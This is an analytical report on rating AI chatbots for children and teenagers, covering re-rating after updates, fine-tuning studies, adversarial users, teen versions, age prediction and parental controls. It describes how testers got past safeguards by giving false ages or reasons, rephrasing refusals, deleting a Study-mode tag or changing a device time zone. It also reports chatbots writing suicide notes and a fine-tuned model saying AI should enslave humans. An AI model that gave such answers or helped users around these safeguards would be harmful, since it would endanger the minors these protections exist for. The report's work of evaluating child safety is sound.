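In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models the same sensitive questions. The share GPT-4 answered fell from 21 percent to 5 percent, while the share GPT-3.5 answered rose from 2 percent to 8 percent. Both models are now very old, but the result shows that one company's updates can change the behavior of two products in opposite directions within three months.

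Newer versions have improved on some harms but not on others. The four assistants in Common Sense Media's November 2025 tests had become better at responding to explicit statements about suicide, but not to gradual warning signs. A rater who retested only the explicit statements would have concluded that the assistants deserved a better rating.

Some updates change little. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both ranked much lower in longer conversations. A rater could have anticipated the newer version's main weakness from the older one's results, although similar ranks don't guarantee similar failure rates.

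How much a model seems to change after an update also depends on what the tester measures. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, the new model equaled or beat professionals on 70.9 percent of a set of work tasks, compared with 38.8 percent for GPT-5. On one programming test, it scored only 3.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1. Neither figure measures suitability for children, but a rater who saw only the programming score might conclude that little had changed.

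Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and helpful answers. The model then complied with about 32 percent of harmful requests, up from about 5 percent.

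The effect can also spread far beyond the subject of the training. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. They then asked both models questions that were unrelated to code and chosen to bring out the effect. The fine-tuned model gave seriously misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

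The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make a model less safe. But the code was the same in both cases, so a rater who knew only that a business had trained its assistant on insecure code could not have predicted whether the effect would appear.

### Which changes call for new tests

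A rating is an inference from test conversations. An update can weaken that inference if it changes what the model receives, how the model computes its reply, or what reaches the user. A re-rating rule should require evaluators to identify, for each update, which of the old test conversations could now turn out differently.

If an update or changed setting could not have altered any of the test results, the old evidence remains usable. If the rater can identify in advance which results could have changed, retesting only those is enough. If almost any of them could have changed, the product needs a new rating, with fresh tests across the label's whole scope. The new rating may be the same as the old one.

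| Change | What happens to the old evidence |
|---|---|
| New price or app icon | It remains usable |
| Return to a version already tested, with the same configuration | The evidence for that version is usable again |
| New phone number in the crisis message | It remains usable, after a check that the number appears and works |
| Stricter filter for one subject | Partial retest of that subject and related harmless questions |
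| New web search tool | Partial retest if only some conversations can use it, otherwise a new rating |
| General rewrite of the system prompt | New rating |
| New or retrained model | New rating |

The stricter filter needs to be tested for helpful replies it blocks as well as harmful replies it lets through. A filter that only blocks replies can't make the model write anything more dangerous, but it could block a sympathetic answer to a suicidal teenager. A test that only counts harmful replies would miss that.

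When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, it also said it was refining its system prompts to reduce sycophancy. Older evidence about that version would apply fully only if OpenAI had also restored the old prompt and other settings.

The failure rate a label can support depends heavily on how the rater classifies a change to the assistant. Suppose an assistant has passed 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and passes another 300 after an update. If the update could not have affected its behavior, the rater can count all 3,300 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.09 percent. If the update could have affected any reply, only the last 300 count and the bound is 1 percent, 11 times as high.

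Companies will want to call their updates minor, and they may be wrong even when they are sincere. OpenAI expected a subtle change in April 2025 and later concluded that no launch is "small". Grok's instructions changed without anyone at xAI intending it. A rater should therefore run a short set of the most important tests after every update, including those that supposedly can't affect behavior.

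The rater should also compare the current product with the last fully tested version. If each comparison goes back only to the previous update, ten minor changes could add up to a major one without triggering a new rating. Changes can also cause trouble in combination, as they did in GPT-4o's update, where each part had seemed beneficial individually.

Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's safety online, proposes a simpler rule for toys. She wants a new safety evaluation before a manufacturer switches AI providers, adds conversational abilities or changes the filter. She compares such changes to changing the material of a stuffed animal, which few people would expect a company to do without a safety check.

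A company can apply her rule before release, and it would have covered Kumma's return with a new model. But it doesn't clearly cover a change to a model's instructions, which was enough to cause Grok's failure. She also asks for test records for every version that "materially altered" a toy's interactions with children, but a manufacturer may not know whether an update did this until someone has tested it.

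### A new persona, model and memory feature

Suppose a homework assistant for teenagers has a "13+" label based on 3,000 tests, all of which it passed. Its operator then makes three changes, one at a time.

The operator first changes the assistant's persona from a patient tutor to a playful friend. If only the name and picture on the screen change, and the model never receives them, the old evidence is still usable. But a persona is normally set by instructions to the model, and two of the three instruction lines that xAI blamed for Grok's failure were about tone and being engaging. The rater should therefore repeat the tests for every severe harm, in both long and short conversations. Tests of features the persona can't affect, such as whether a parent can set a time limit, don't need repeating.

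If the new persona encourages teenagers to use the assistant for company instead of homework help, the product needs a new rating even if it passes the original tests again. Those tests covered a different use, so they can't show how the assistant behaves with a lonely teenager who talks to it every night.

If the operator replaces the model, the product needs a new rating because the new weights could affect every reply. The new model may well be safer, as Kumma's seems to have been, but the old rating didn't test it. The rater can reuse the old prompts, which reduces the work and allows a direct comparison, but should include some new ones in case the developer has trained the model on the published prompts.

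Full tests for every new model would be slow and expensive, and could keep a safer version from users. This is the strongest objection to requiring them, and a good reason to let a company release an improvement before the rater has finished. But the old results still aren't evidence about the new model, so the label should not present them that way in the meantime.

Finally, the operator adds a memory feature that saves notes between conversations. In Bensal and colleagues' experiments, saved notes made GPT-5.2 much more likely to adopt a user's mistaken moral view. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad increase. The old tests used accounts without saved notes, so they can't show how the assistant behaves with them.

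They can still be useful for users who keep memory off, provided that those users' prompts and model haven't changed. Suppose that memory is active in 20 percent of conversations and that the assistant passes 300 new tests with it on. The upper bound is 0.1 percent without memory and 1 percent with it, so the overall bound is about

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28 percent.

Confidence in this combined figure is slightly lower, about 90 percent, because both bounds have to hold at once. The rater would need about 500 clean tests with memory on to lower the overall bound to 0.2 percent. If memory is active in 90 percent of conversations, the rater would need about 1,400, which makes the partial retest nearly half the size of the original evaluation.

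To certify a failure rate below 0.2 percent for users with memory on, and not just on average across all users, testers would need to run about 1,500 tests on accounts with saved notes and see no failures.

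## Users who try to defeat the safeguards

Most users in the tests and examples so far caused failures without meaning to. An adversarial user tries to get behavior that the safeguards should prevent, and may keep trying after a refusal. A rater has to decide whether a failure caused on purpose should count against the label.

### Teenagers and attackers

A curious teenager asks how much alcohol it takes to get drunk, gets a refusal, and asks again in different words. The teenager may not think of this as getting around a safeguard, and such rephrasing is hard to separate from ordinary variation between users, so a label for teenagers has to cover it.

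Other users lie about their age or their reason for asking, which takes no skill. A company can try to check a user's age, but it can't check whether a question is really for homework. If it refused everyone who gave that reason, it would also turn away students who were telling the truth.

A skilled attacker may spend hours or days on one product and write software to help. Few 13-year-olds can do this. But an attacker may publish what they find, and then a teenager only has to copy it.

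A teenager with an eating disorder who lies to get a starvation diet is both the attacker and the victim, whereas in most security problems these are different people. The user's cheating is therefore a poor reason to ignore the harm.

### Two games with locked content

Game raters faced a version of this problem in 2005. *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* had a Mature (17+) rating when an outsider released a software patch that unlocked sexually explicit material. The developer, Rockstar, had left the material on the discs but made it inaccessible. The ESRB (2005) revoked the rating on July 20, 12 days after opening an investigation. Shops had to stop selling the game until they put "Adults Only" stickers on their copies or exchanged them for a version without the material.

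The head of Take-Two Interactive, Rockstar's parent company, objected that the board had re-rated a game because of a third party's unauthorized modification, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The decision was expensive for Take-Two, which lowered its financial forecasts (Take-Two Interactive, 2005). Wal-Mart and Best Buy had reportedly already pulled the game.

The ESRB's reasons were that the discs contained relevant, undisclosed material and that the patch had spread widely. Neither reason depends on whether Rockstar wanted players to see the material. From then on, publishers had to disclose or remove such content, even if they never meant players to reach it.

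In May 2006 the ESRB changed its rating of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* from Teen to Mature. One reason was a locked file on the PC disc that let players see topless characters if they used an outside tool. According to *Oblivion Rating Changed To Mature*, the publisher, Bethesda, replied that it had hidden nothing and that the game had no nudity without a third party's modification. But the ESRB (2006) had also found more detailed blood and gore than it had first considered. The gore probably mattered more, because the Mature rating also covered the Xbox 360 version, where players couldn't reach the file.

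The ESRB (2006) also told parents that no rating service can account for modifications that players create. Together, the two decisions make a publisher responsible for everything it ships, including locked content, but not for what players add.

This principle is hard to apply to an assistant. Rockstar could have listed what was on its discs, but a developer can't list everything an assistant might write. Users also don't need a patch, since they can type their request into the ordinary chat window. The closest match to a player's modification is an open model that somebody has downloaded and retrained. A rating of the original model shouldn't have to cover the retrained version.

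### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to its game Fortnite, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model to let it hold spoken conversations. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that on the first day a player swore at the character and it swore back. Epic had written instructions and filters to prevent replies that broke its rules. It had also switched the feature off by default for children, who needed a parent's consent to use it.

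Epic said it had sent out a fix within 30 minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. In 2005, by contrast, shops had to put stickers on boxes. A company that can repair a product this quickly can fairly argue that the product shouldn't lose its rating over one clip. But the fix covered a failure that players had already found, and they kept looking for others.

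Epic also designed Vader to eventually leave a player's squad if the player repeatedly tries to make him break the rules. The player then can't recruit him again in that session.

Tighter safeguards can make a product less useful or less fun. Aftermath, a games news site, reported that some players found Vader boring after the changes. Similarly, a homework assistant with tighter safeguards might refuse to explain how alcohol affects the liver.

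### ChatGPT and three invented 13-year-olds

*Fake Friend* (2025) is a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. Researchers registered three ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-old personas. One persona was depressed and suicidal, another was fixated on losing weight, and the third wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. Each had 20 prompts and up to two hours of conversation.

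ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts. The first came within two minutes of registration, and after 72 minutes it wrote suicide notes. When it refused, the researchers could often get an answer by giving a simple false reason for asking. Imran Ahmed, who runs the center, said in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) that the researchers "weren't trying to trick ChatGPT". Some of their replies were plainly untrue, but a teenager could easily have thought of them.

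The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts to the model 20 times through the API. They judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53 percent) harmful, and 297 of those also suggested how to continue the conversation.

The 53 percent figure is widely quoted, but it is weaker evidence than the conversations in the app:

- The API requests came from no account, so the model couldn't see a registered age. Only one of the 60 prompts gives one.
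- The prompts range from requests for a suicide method to whether steroids make people taller. A different selection would have produced a different percentage.
- "Harmful" meant that an answer could lead to injury or unsafe behavior, even if it came with a warning. A second researcher checked the labels, but the methodology doesn't give a rate of agreement.

None of this discredits the conversations in the app. The researchers used the real product on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges. The exchanges show that a teenager could have obtained these answers with little effort, though not how often ChatGPT failed real teenagers.

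O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* that OpenAI didn't directly address the study's findings. The company said that conversations can start out harmless and become more sensitive, and that it was working on better ways to detect distress. It also said ChatGPT is trained to encourage people who mention self-harm to contact a professional or someone they trust.

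In October the center published a smaller test, which Futurism describes. GPT-5 gave harmful responses 63 times out of 120 and GPT-4o 52 times. Ahmed called the newer model an "upgrade" that was potentially more harmful, but with samples this small the gap could easily be chance. OpenAI objected that the center had used the API, which lacks the app's extra protections, and that the results didn't reflect improvements made in early October. The company said in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that its October 3 update had reduced responses falling short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent in conversations about distress.

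The objection about the API is reasonable, since app and API results often differ, but it doesn't show that the app was safer. In the first test, 36 prompts produced at least one harmful response through the API, compared with 45 in the app. The two counts aren't directly comparable, though, because in the app the researchers could argue with a refusal.

### What persistence does to a failure rate

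Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
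| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

About 63 percent of users who try 100 times will get past a safeguard that fails in 1 percent of attempts. If the company cuts the failure rate to 0.1 percent, a user needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance of success. That would stop most bored teenagers, but not someone who has automated the attempts.

The formula can be badly wrong when attempts aren't independent, as the center's results show. If each response had independently had a 53 percent chance of being harmful, fewer than one prompt in a million would have produced 20 harmless responses in a row. But 24 of the 60 prompts did, and the other 36 produced harmful responses 89 percent of the time. Whether a response was harmful depended mostly on the prompt, so a user who repeats a refused question word for word gains little. With the correction for repeated prompts, the 1,200 responses count as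 at most about 80 independent ones.

The formula can also underestimate the risk. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts are more likely to work. Arguing can help too, as it did for the simulated teenagers in Mock and colleagues' study.

Users also learn from one another. If 100 people each make one attempt with a 1 percent chance of success, there is again a 63 percent chance that somebody succeeds. If that person posts the wording online, everyone who copies it may have a much better chance than 1 percent. Similarly, one person's patch for *San Andreas* worked for every player who downloaded it.

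Companies can limit the number of attempts, as Epic did. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a limit of five keeps the total chance to about 5 percent. But if the limit resets with each session, it only delays a user who is willing to come back.

A rater can avoid assuming that attempts are independent by testing persistent users instead of single messages. If 3,000 single attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.1 percent per attempt, which by the formula gives about 1 percent for a user who tries ten times. The rater could instead create 300 independent test personas who each try up to ten times. If none succeeds, the bound is also about 1 percent, for the same number of messages, and it holds even if a persona's attempts affect one another. The personas still have to persist the way real teenagers do.

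### How well current safeguards hold

Government and international evaluators mostly study skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that by the end of 2025 it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But this was getting harder. For some kinds of request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. In February 2026 the institute reported that it could still get past the best-defended systems.

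The November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have had about a 7 percent chance of succeeding. The February 2026 edition again found that safeguards were improving but that attackers could still get around them, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

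Leading models now differ greatly in how much it costs to defeat their safeguards. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and the organization found no general way past their safeguards for less than an estimated $14,000.

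These results don't carry over directly to a label for teenagers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK institute, reports that getting past the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. A model can therefore give a 14-year-old a dangerous diet even if it is very hard to get weapons advice from it.

Tests before release also don't always predict how a system behaves in real use, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Singh (2026) proved in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no matter how long tests last, they can't rule out harmful behavior that begins only after they end.

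### Which misuse should count

A rater could exclude misuse, which would simplify testing and keep a company from losing its rating because someone tricked its assistant, but the rater would then have to define misuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate notes that OpenAI's usage policies forbid people to use its services to harm themselves. Under a literal reading of that rule, a suicidal teenager who asks ChatGPT about methods is misusing it, so a label that excluded misuse would not cover the failure that parents fear most.

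A rater could instead rate an assistant by the worst behavior anyone can get from it. This makes sense for help with weapons, where one success could kill many people and skilled attackers are the main concern. It would be nearly useless for age ratings, because the UK institute's results suggest that almost every assistant would get the worst rating, including those whose makers had spent the most on protection. The ratings would not help parents choose a product, and companies would have less reason to improve.

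The third possibility is to include foreseeable misuse, meaning what the people named on the label can be expected to try with the skill and time they have. The *San Andreas* decision came close to this, since the ESRB considered how widely the patch had spread as well as what it unlocked. Two invented products show what the choice of rule does:

| Share of users who get a harmful answer | Product A | Product B |
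|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who ask once and accept a refusal | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Teenagers who try up to ten times and may lie | 0.5% | 20% |
| Experts with a week to spend | 100% | 100% |

If the label promises a rate below 1 percent, both products pass when the rater excludes misuse and fail when the rater uses the worst obtainable behavior. Only the rule about foreseeable misuse gives them different results, and most parents would want to know the difference.

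The rule is also fairer to companies, because they can prepare for what teenagers commonly do. But "foreseeable" is vague, and raters have little evidence of how often teenagers lie to assistants or how many times they try. What is foreseeable also changes, because a trick that only experts know this month may be widely shared on social media next month.

A rater can make the rule more precise by publishing a limit on testers' effort, such as ten attempts in everyday language. Testers could give false ages and reasons but could not use specialist tools. The tests should include any trick that has spread widely among teenagers. The rater should also count refusals of harmless questions, since a company could otherwise pass by making its assistant refuse almost everything.

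When a label doesn't state how hard testers tried to defeat the safeguards, two people can disagree about the label while agreeing about the product. When the center published its first test, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers, partly because it had better guardrails than chatbots built as romantic partners. O'Brien and Ortutay noted that a savvy teenager could get around those guardrails. Both could be right, because a parent can't tell from "moderate risk" how hard the testers pushed. A label could include that information by stating, for example, that fewer than 1 in 100 test users posing as teenagers got instructions for self-harm within ten attempts.

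## Labelling a restricted version for one group of users

A company can change the product to fit a simple label instead of wording the label more carefully. It can build a version with stricter rules and fewer features, admit only teenagers or children, and seek a label for that version. This fixes the users and the configuration, two terms of the full claim, so a rater has less to test. But the label then depends on whether the company can recognize the right users and whether the restrictions work.

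### How a minor's version works

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, for users aged 13 to 17. Google has a version of Gemini for children under 13. Neither seems to be a new model. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the October assessment that rated the product "Unacceptable", describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for certain accounts. A minor's version typically works in four steps:

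1. The company establishes who is a minor. Google relies on parents, who switch Gemini on for a child through an account linked to their own. OpenAI puts users in the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17, or if its software predicts that they are under 18.
2. The software applies stricter rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.
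3. The software limits some features and adds others. Gemini for under-13s doesn't remember conversations, and ChatGPT's Study mode gives hints instead of answers.
4. Parents can link their account to the teenager's. They can then set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in Study mode. They also get alerts about dangerous conversations, but they can't read the chats.

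A failure at one step limits what the later ones can do. Suppose a company recognizes 90 percent of its teenage users, 30 percent of those have a linked parent, and the alert system catches 80 percent of crises. Parents then hear about

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 22 percent

of teenagers' crises. A perfect alert system would raise this only to 27 percent, because most parents would still have no linked account.

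OpenAI's main argument for a teen version is that teenagers already use AI. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, says in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that without a safe space, teenagers will go to a less safe model. This is a good reason to build the product, but it only compares it with less safe ones. When OpenAI first announced its plans, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2025) replied that "just labeling something a teen version does not make it safe for teens".

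### Recognizing minors

Age prediction matters most for teenagers who gave a false birthdate, since those who told the truth are already in the teen version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals the prediction uses: the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed.

The institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers would. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. It sometimes repeated the age in its replies, but no account moved to the teen version. A parent who saw such a reply might well assume that the teen protections were on.

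OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. In the meantime, users get some added protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The seven-day test therefore can't show that the accounts would have stayed in the adult version, but it does show that a 13-year-old with a false birthdate can spend at least a week there. The delay also seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, which said the company would default to the under-18 version when it wasn't confident about someone's age.

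Nobody outside OpenAI can say how often its age prediction is wrong. Torney pointed out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that the company had not published the share of teenagers the system misses or the share of adults it wrongly restricts.

The software can also wrongly conclude that a teenager has turned 18. The account is then moved out of the teen version, and its link to the parent ends. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, a parent can't verify the teenager's age for them. The teenager has to do it, and many won't want the restrictions back.

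### Whether chatbots act on a child's age

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), the largest test of this problem, looked at younger children. It covers five assistants that people can use without an account: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers used a program to type messages into the assistants' websites as a child of 5, 7, 9 or 11, a teenager or an adult. Some of the children's messages gave an age or school grade ("i am 9 years old"). Others only hinted at the child's age through spelling mistakes, schoolwork or favorite TV shows. After each message, the program asked the assistant to guess the user's age.

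| What the child had written | Guesses under 13 |
|---|---|
| One hint | 19% |
| Six hints in one conversation | 42% |
| One statement of age or grade | 93% |
| Six hints, then one or more statements | 99% |

Hints worked much better for the youngest children. After six hints, the assistants recognized the 5-year-old as a child in 10 of 15 conversations but the 11-year-old in only one. This is unsurprising, since an 11-year-old's homework questions can look a lot like a 13-year-old's.

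None of the assistants blocked a child in any of the 720 experiments with child personas. At the time, four of the five companies barred children under 13, and Google allowed them only with a parent's consent. In two experiments the assistant suggested having a trusted adult around, but it didn't question whether the child should be using it.

The researchers call this "willful ignorance", partly because the assistants were more willing to guess the age of someone who seemed older. A simpler explanation for the lack of blocking is that the companies hadn't given the model any instruction or means to act on its guess. This fits the follow-up, in which the researchers instructed Gemini 3 in a system prompt to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It did so in 59 of 60 conversations where a child stated their age or grade once. With a single hint, it ended only 6 of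 72 conversations, all with the 5-year-old.

The test is limited evidence about teen versions. The users were logged out, so a system like OpenAI's had no account history to analyze. The program also kept asking the assistants to guess an age, which real children rarely do. But together with the institute's tests, it suggests that the information a model has about a user's age can be completely separate from the protections on the account.

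In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that it had tested Grok's app, website and X account using test accounts that represented teenagers. Grok, too, did not effectively identify the testers as teenagers, so they could use the full adult product, including companions built for erotic role-play.

### Stricter rules

Even when a user has the right version, its rules still have to work. The institute was able to compare ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a new teen version. It ran about half of its 4,000 prompts on teen accounts between July 13 and August 17, then repeated them on accounts with the new version between August 25 and September 28.

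ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play in both periods, and it generally didn't give out methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It was less consistent with indirect requests. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it took the role of a partner. It also told testers "You don't have to stop talking to me" in the same words before and after the launch, even though the new rules were meant to discourage dependence.

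Responses to crises changed more. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor.

| ChatGPT's reply to these prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
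| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

These figures don't prove that the teen version made ChatGPT worse, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, as the institute acknowledges. The drop from 77 to 74 percent amounts to about six prompts, which could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell more, mostly in a few subjects. For depression, the referral rate fell from 63 to 3 percent. OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18 in the period studied. Both findings could be true, because the total can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or mention a crisis.

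"Teens" is also a broad group. The institute found no meaningful difference between the replies to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. The replies had become about half as long but harder to read, with the average reading level on matched mental health prompts rising from about eighth grade to nearly tenth. A 13-year-old in distress may not understand the advice, even if a psychiatrist would approve of its content.

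Gemini for under-13s has a more extreme version of the same problem. Google knows the child's age from the supervised account, so it avoids most of the difficulty OpenAI has in predicting age. But according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Gemini Under 13*, a 5-year-old and a 12-year-old get the same replies, and the average reply was written at a level between 10th and 11th grade.

The filters were also inconsistent. Gemini refused to tell testers where to get caffeine or to write a story about a monster chasing a girl. Yet it gave child accounts specific instructions for getting marijuana, ecstasy and LSD, and testers didn't need to trick it. The assessment doesn't report how often this happens, but instructions for buying LSD are bad enough that even a few examples count heavily against a product for children.

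Removing a feature can make a product easier to describe on a label without making it safer. Gemini for under-13s keeps no memory of conversations, which protects children's privacy, but it also forgot what users had said earlier in the same chat. This undermined its restrictions on harmful content. Testers who had talked about hurting themselves could then get information about dangerous household chemicals.

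Gemini clearly told children that it was a computer and not a friend, and it refused to role-play. These limits are useful, and a rater could check them fairly quickly. The institute still recommends that children aged 6 to 12 use Gemini only with close supervision, and that younger children not use chatbots at all.

Grok's "Kids Mode" shows that a mode's name guarantees little about how it behaves. With the mode switched on, Common Sense Media's testers still got sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. Torney concluded that "Kids Mode doesn't work". The published summary gives no failure rates, but the findings undermine the name, which gave parents who turned the mode on reason to think Grok was suitable for their children.

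### Parental controls and alerts

Because parental controls let families adjust the product, one label covers several configurations. According to OpenAI, a parent may be able to turn off the "Reduce sensitive content" setting on a teenager's account. Two teenagers using ChatGPT for Teens can then have different safeguards.

Teenagers can undo some controls themselves. Study Hours work by adding "@study" to the start of each message. If a teenager deletes this once in a chat, ChatGPT leaves Study mode. After testers did this, it completed every assignment they gave it. Quiet Hours locked the app, but testers could get back in by changing the device's time zone.

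OpenAI says the exit from Study Hours is intentional. It consulted education experts and teenagers and chose a flexible default over a hard lock. Its help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, accurately describes the feature as a choice of when new chats start in Study mode. The design could be sensible, since a 17-year-old may reasonably want a quick answer now and then. It is a failure only if a label or advertisement leads parents to expect a lock. The Quiet Hours workaround is harder to defend because OpenAI offers Quiet Hours as a way to limit access.

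A bigger weakness of the alerts is that they reach only parents who have linked their accounts. Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, reports that both the parent and the teenager have to opt in. The teenager can also end the link at any time. Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents don't use tools like these, partly because companies make them hard to find. OpenAI says it wants the teen version to be safe even without parental controls, so a rater should also test unlinked accounts and not assume that a parent will step in.

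OpenAI has since offered an explanation for the alerts that never came on the institute's new accounts, even in hour-long conversations. It says accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it has added this to a help page. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay can't explain every missing alert. The institute doesn't say how many, which makes it hard to judge how much of the result the delay could explain. If OpenAI is right, a worried parent who links the accounts in the evening might still get no warning that night.

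The alerts seem to have become faster. In October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) found that they often arrived more than 24 hours late. On an account tested for weeks after the 2026 launch, two alerts came within an hour, though neither gave the time of the conversation. There were only two alerts for 251 prompts that called for a crisis resource, but a parent needs one timely warning more than a separate alert for each prompt.

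Sending parents more alerts would not always be better. One of the institute's test personas lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have put a real child in that situation in more danger. OpenAI has staff review every flagged conversation before notifying a parent, which may prevent some harmful alerts.

### Meta's use of "PG-13"

A company can also try to explain a restricted version by using a label parents already know. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use PG-13 film ratings to guide the default settings of Instagram's teen accounts. It said its AI characters should also avoid giving teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a PG-13 film.

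The Motion Picture Association, which owns the rating, objected that Meta had not consulted it and demanded that the company stop using the term. It argued that parents would confuse Meta's largely automated moderation with ratings from people who had watched the films. Meta replied that it had never claimed to have the association's certification. The two sides reportedly agreed in 2026 that Meta would use the term much less and make clear that the association had not rated its content.

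The association had the better argument, because raters watch all of a film before rating it PG-13 but can't see everything a chatbot will say. The film rating also has no rules for an AI character that becomes a lonely teenager's closest friend, since a film can't do that. "Guided by PG-13" might still be an honest description of Meta's aims, and it gives parents a useful idea of which subjects Meta wants to avoid.

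A restriction on access is easier for parents to understand. According to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Meta's guidelines now bar teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves. A rater can test whether this restriction works without deciding what would count as PG-13 in a conversation, but the restriction still depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers.

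### The case against age checks

ITIF, a US think tank that works on technology policy, opposes laws that would require age checks for every chatbot user. Its strongest objections concern adults. A check that only asks for a birthdate is easy to cheat. An identity check is more accurate, but it makes people give up their anonymity and shuts out adults without a government ID. Some people use chatbots because they want to discuss health or sexuality in private. ITIF also thinks parents are better placed than a company or legislature to decide what suits their child.

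Predicting age from behavior avoids most identity checks, but it misclassifies people. For example, 100 of 1,000 accounts might belong to minors. If the software catches 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults, the teen version has 90 minors and 45 adults, and 10 minors remain in the adult version. If stricter software catches 99 percent of the minors but flags 20 percent of the adults, only one minor remains in the adult version, but the teen version has 180 adults, nearly twice the number of minors there.

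OpenAI lets these adults leave the restricted version by verifying their age with a selfie or an ID through Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. This reduces the loss of privacy, but an adult still has to trust Persona or accept the restricted version.

ITIF's alternative is a "child flag" that parents would turn on when setting up a child's device. The device would send the flag to apps and websites, and services with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child from that content. Adults wouldn't have to prove their age, and parents would set the flag once per device instead of once per app. The flag would also work for logged-out users, whom account-based prediction can't easily cover. But it would protect only children whose parents set it, and a child using an old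 phone or a friend's laptop without the flag would look like an adult.

*AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, responds to OpenAI's plan to offer erotica to verified adults. It argues that chatbot companies need some form of age assurance, either traditional verification or age prediction. This seems right for any company that runs separate versions for adults and minors, because it has to decide which version each user gets.

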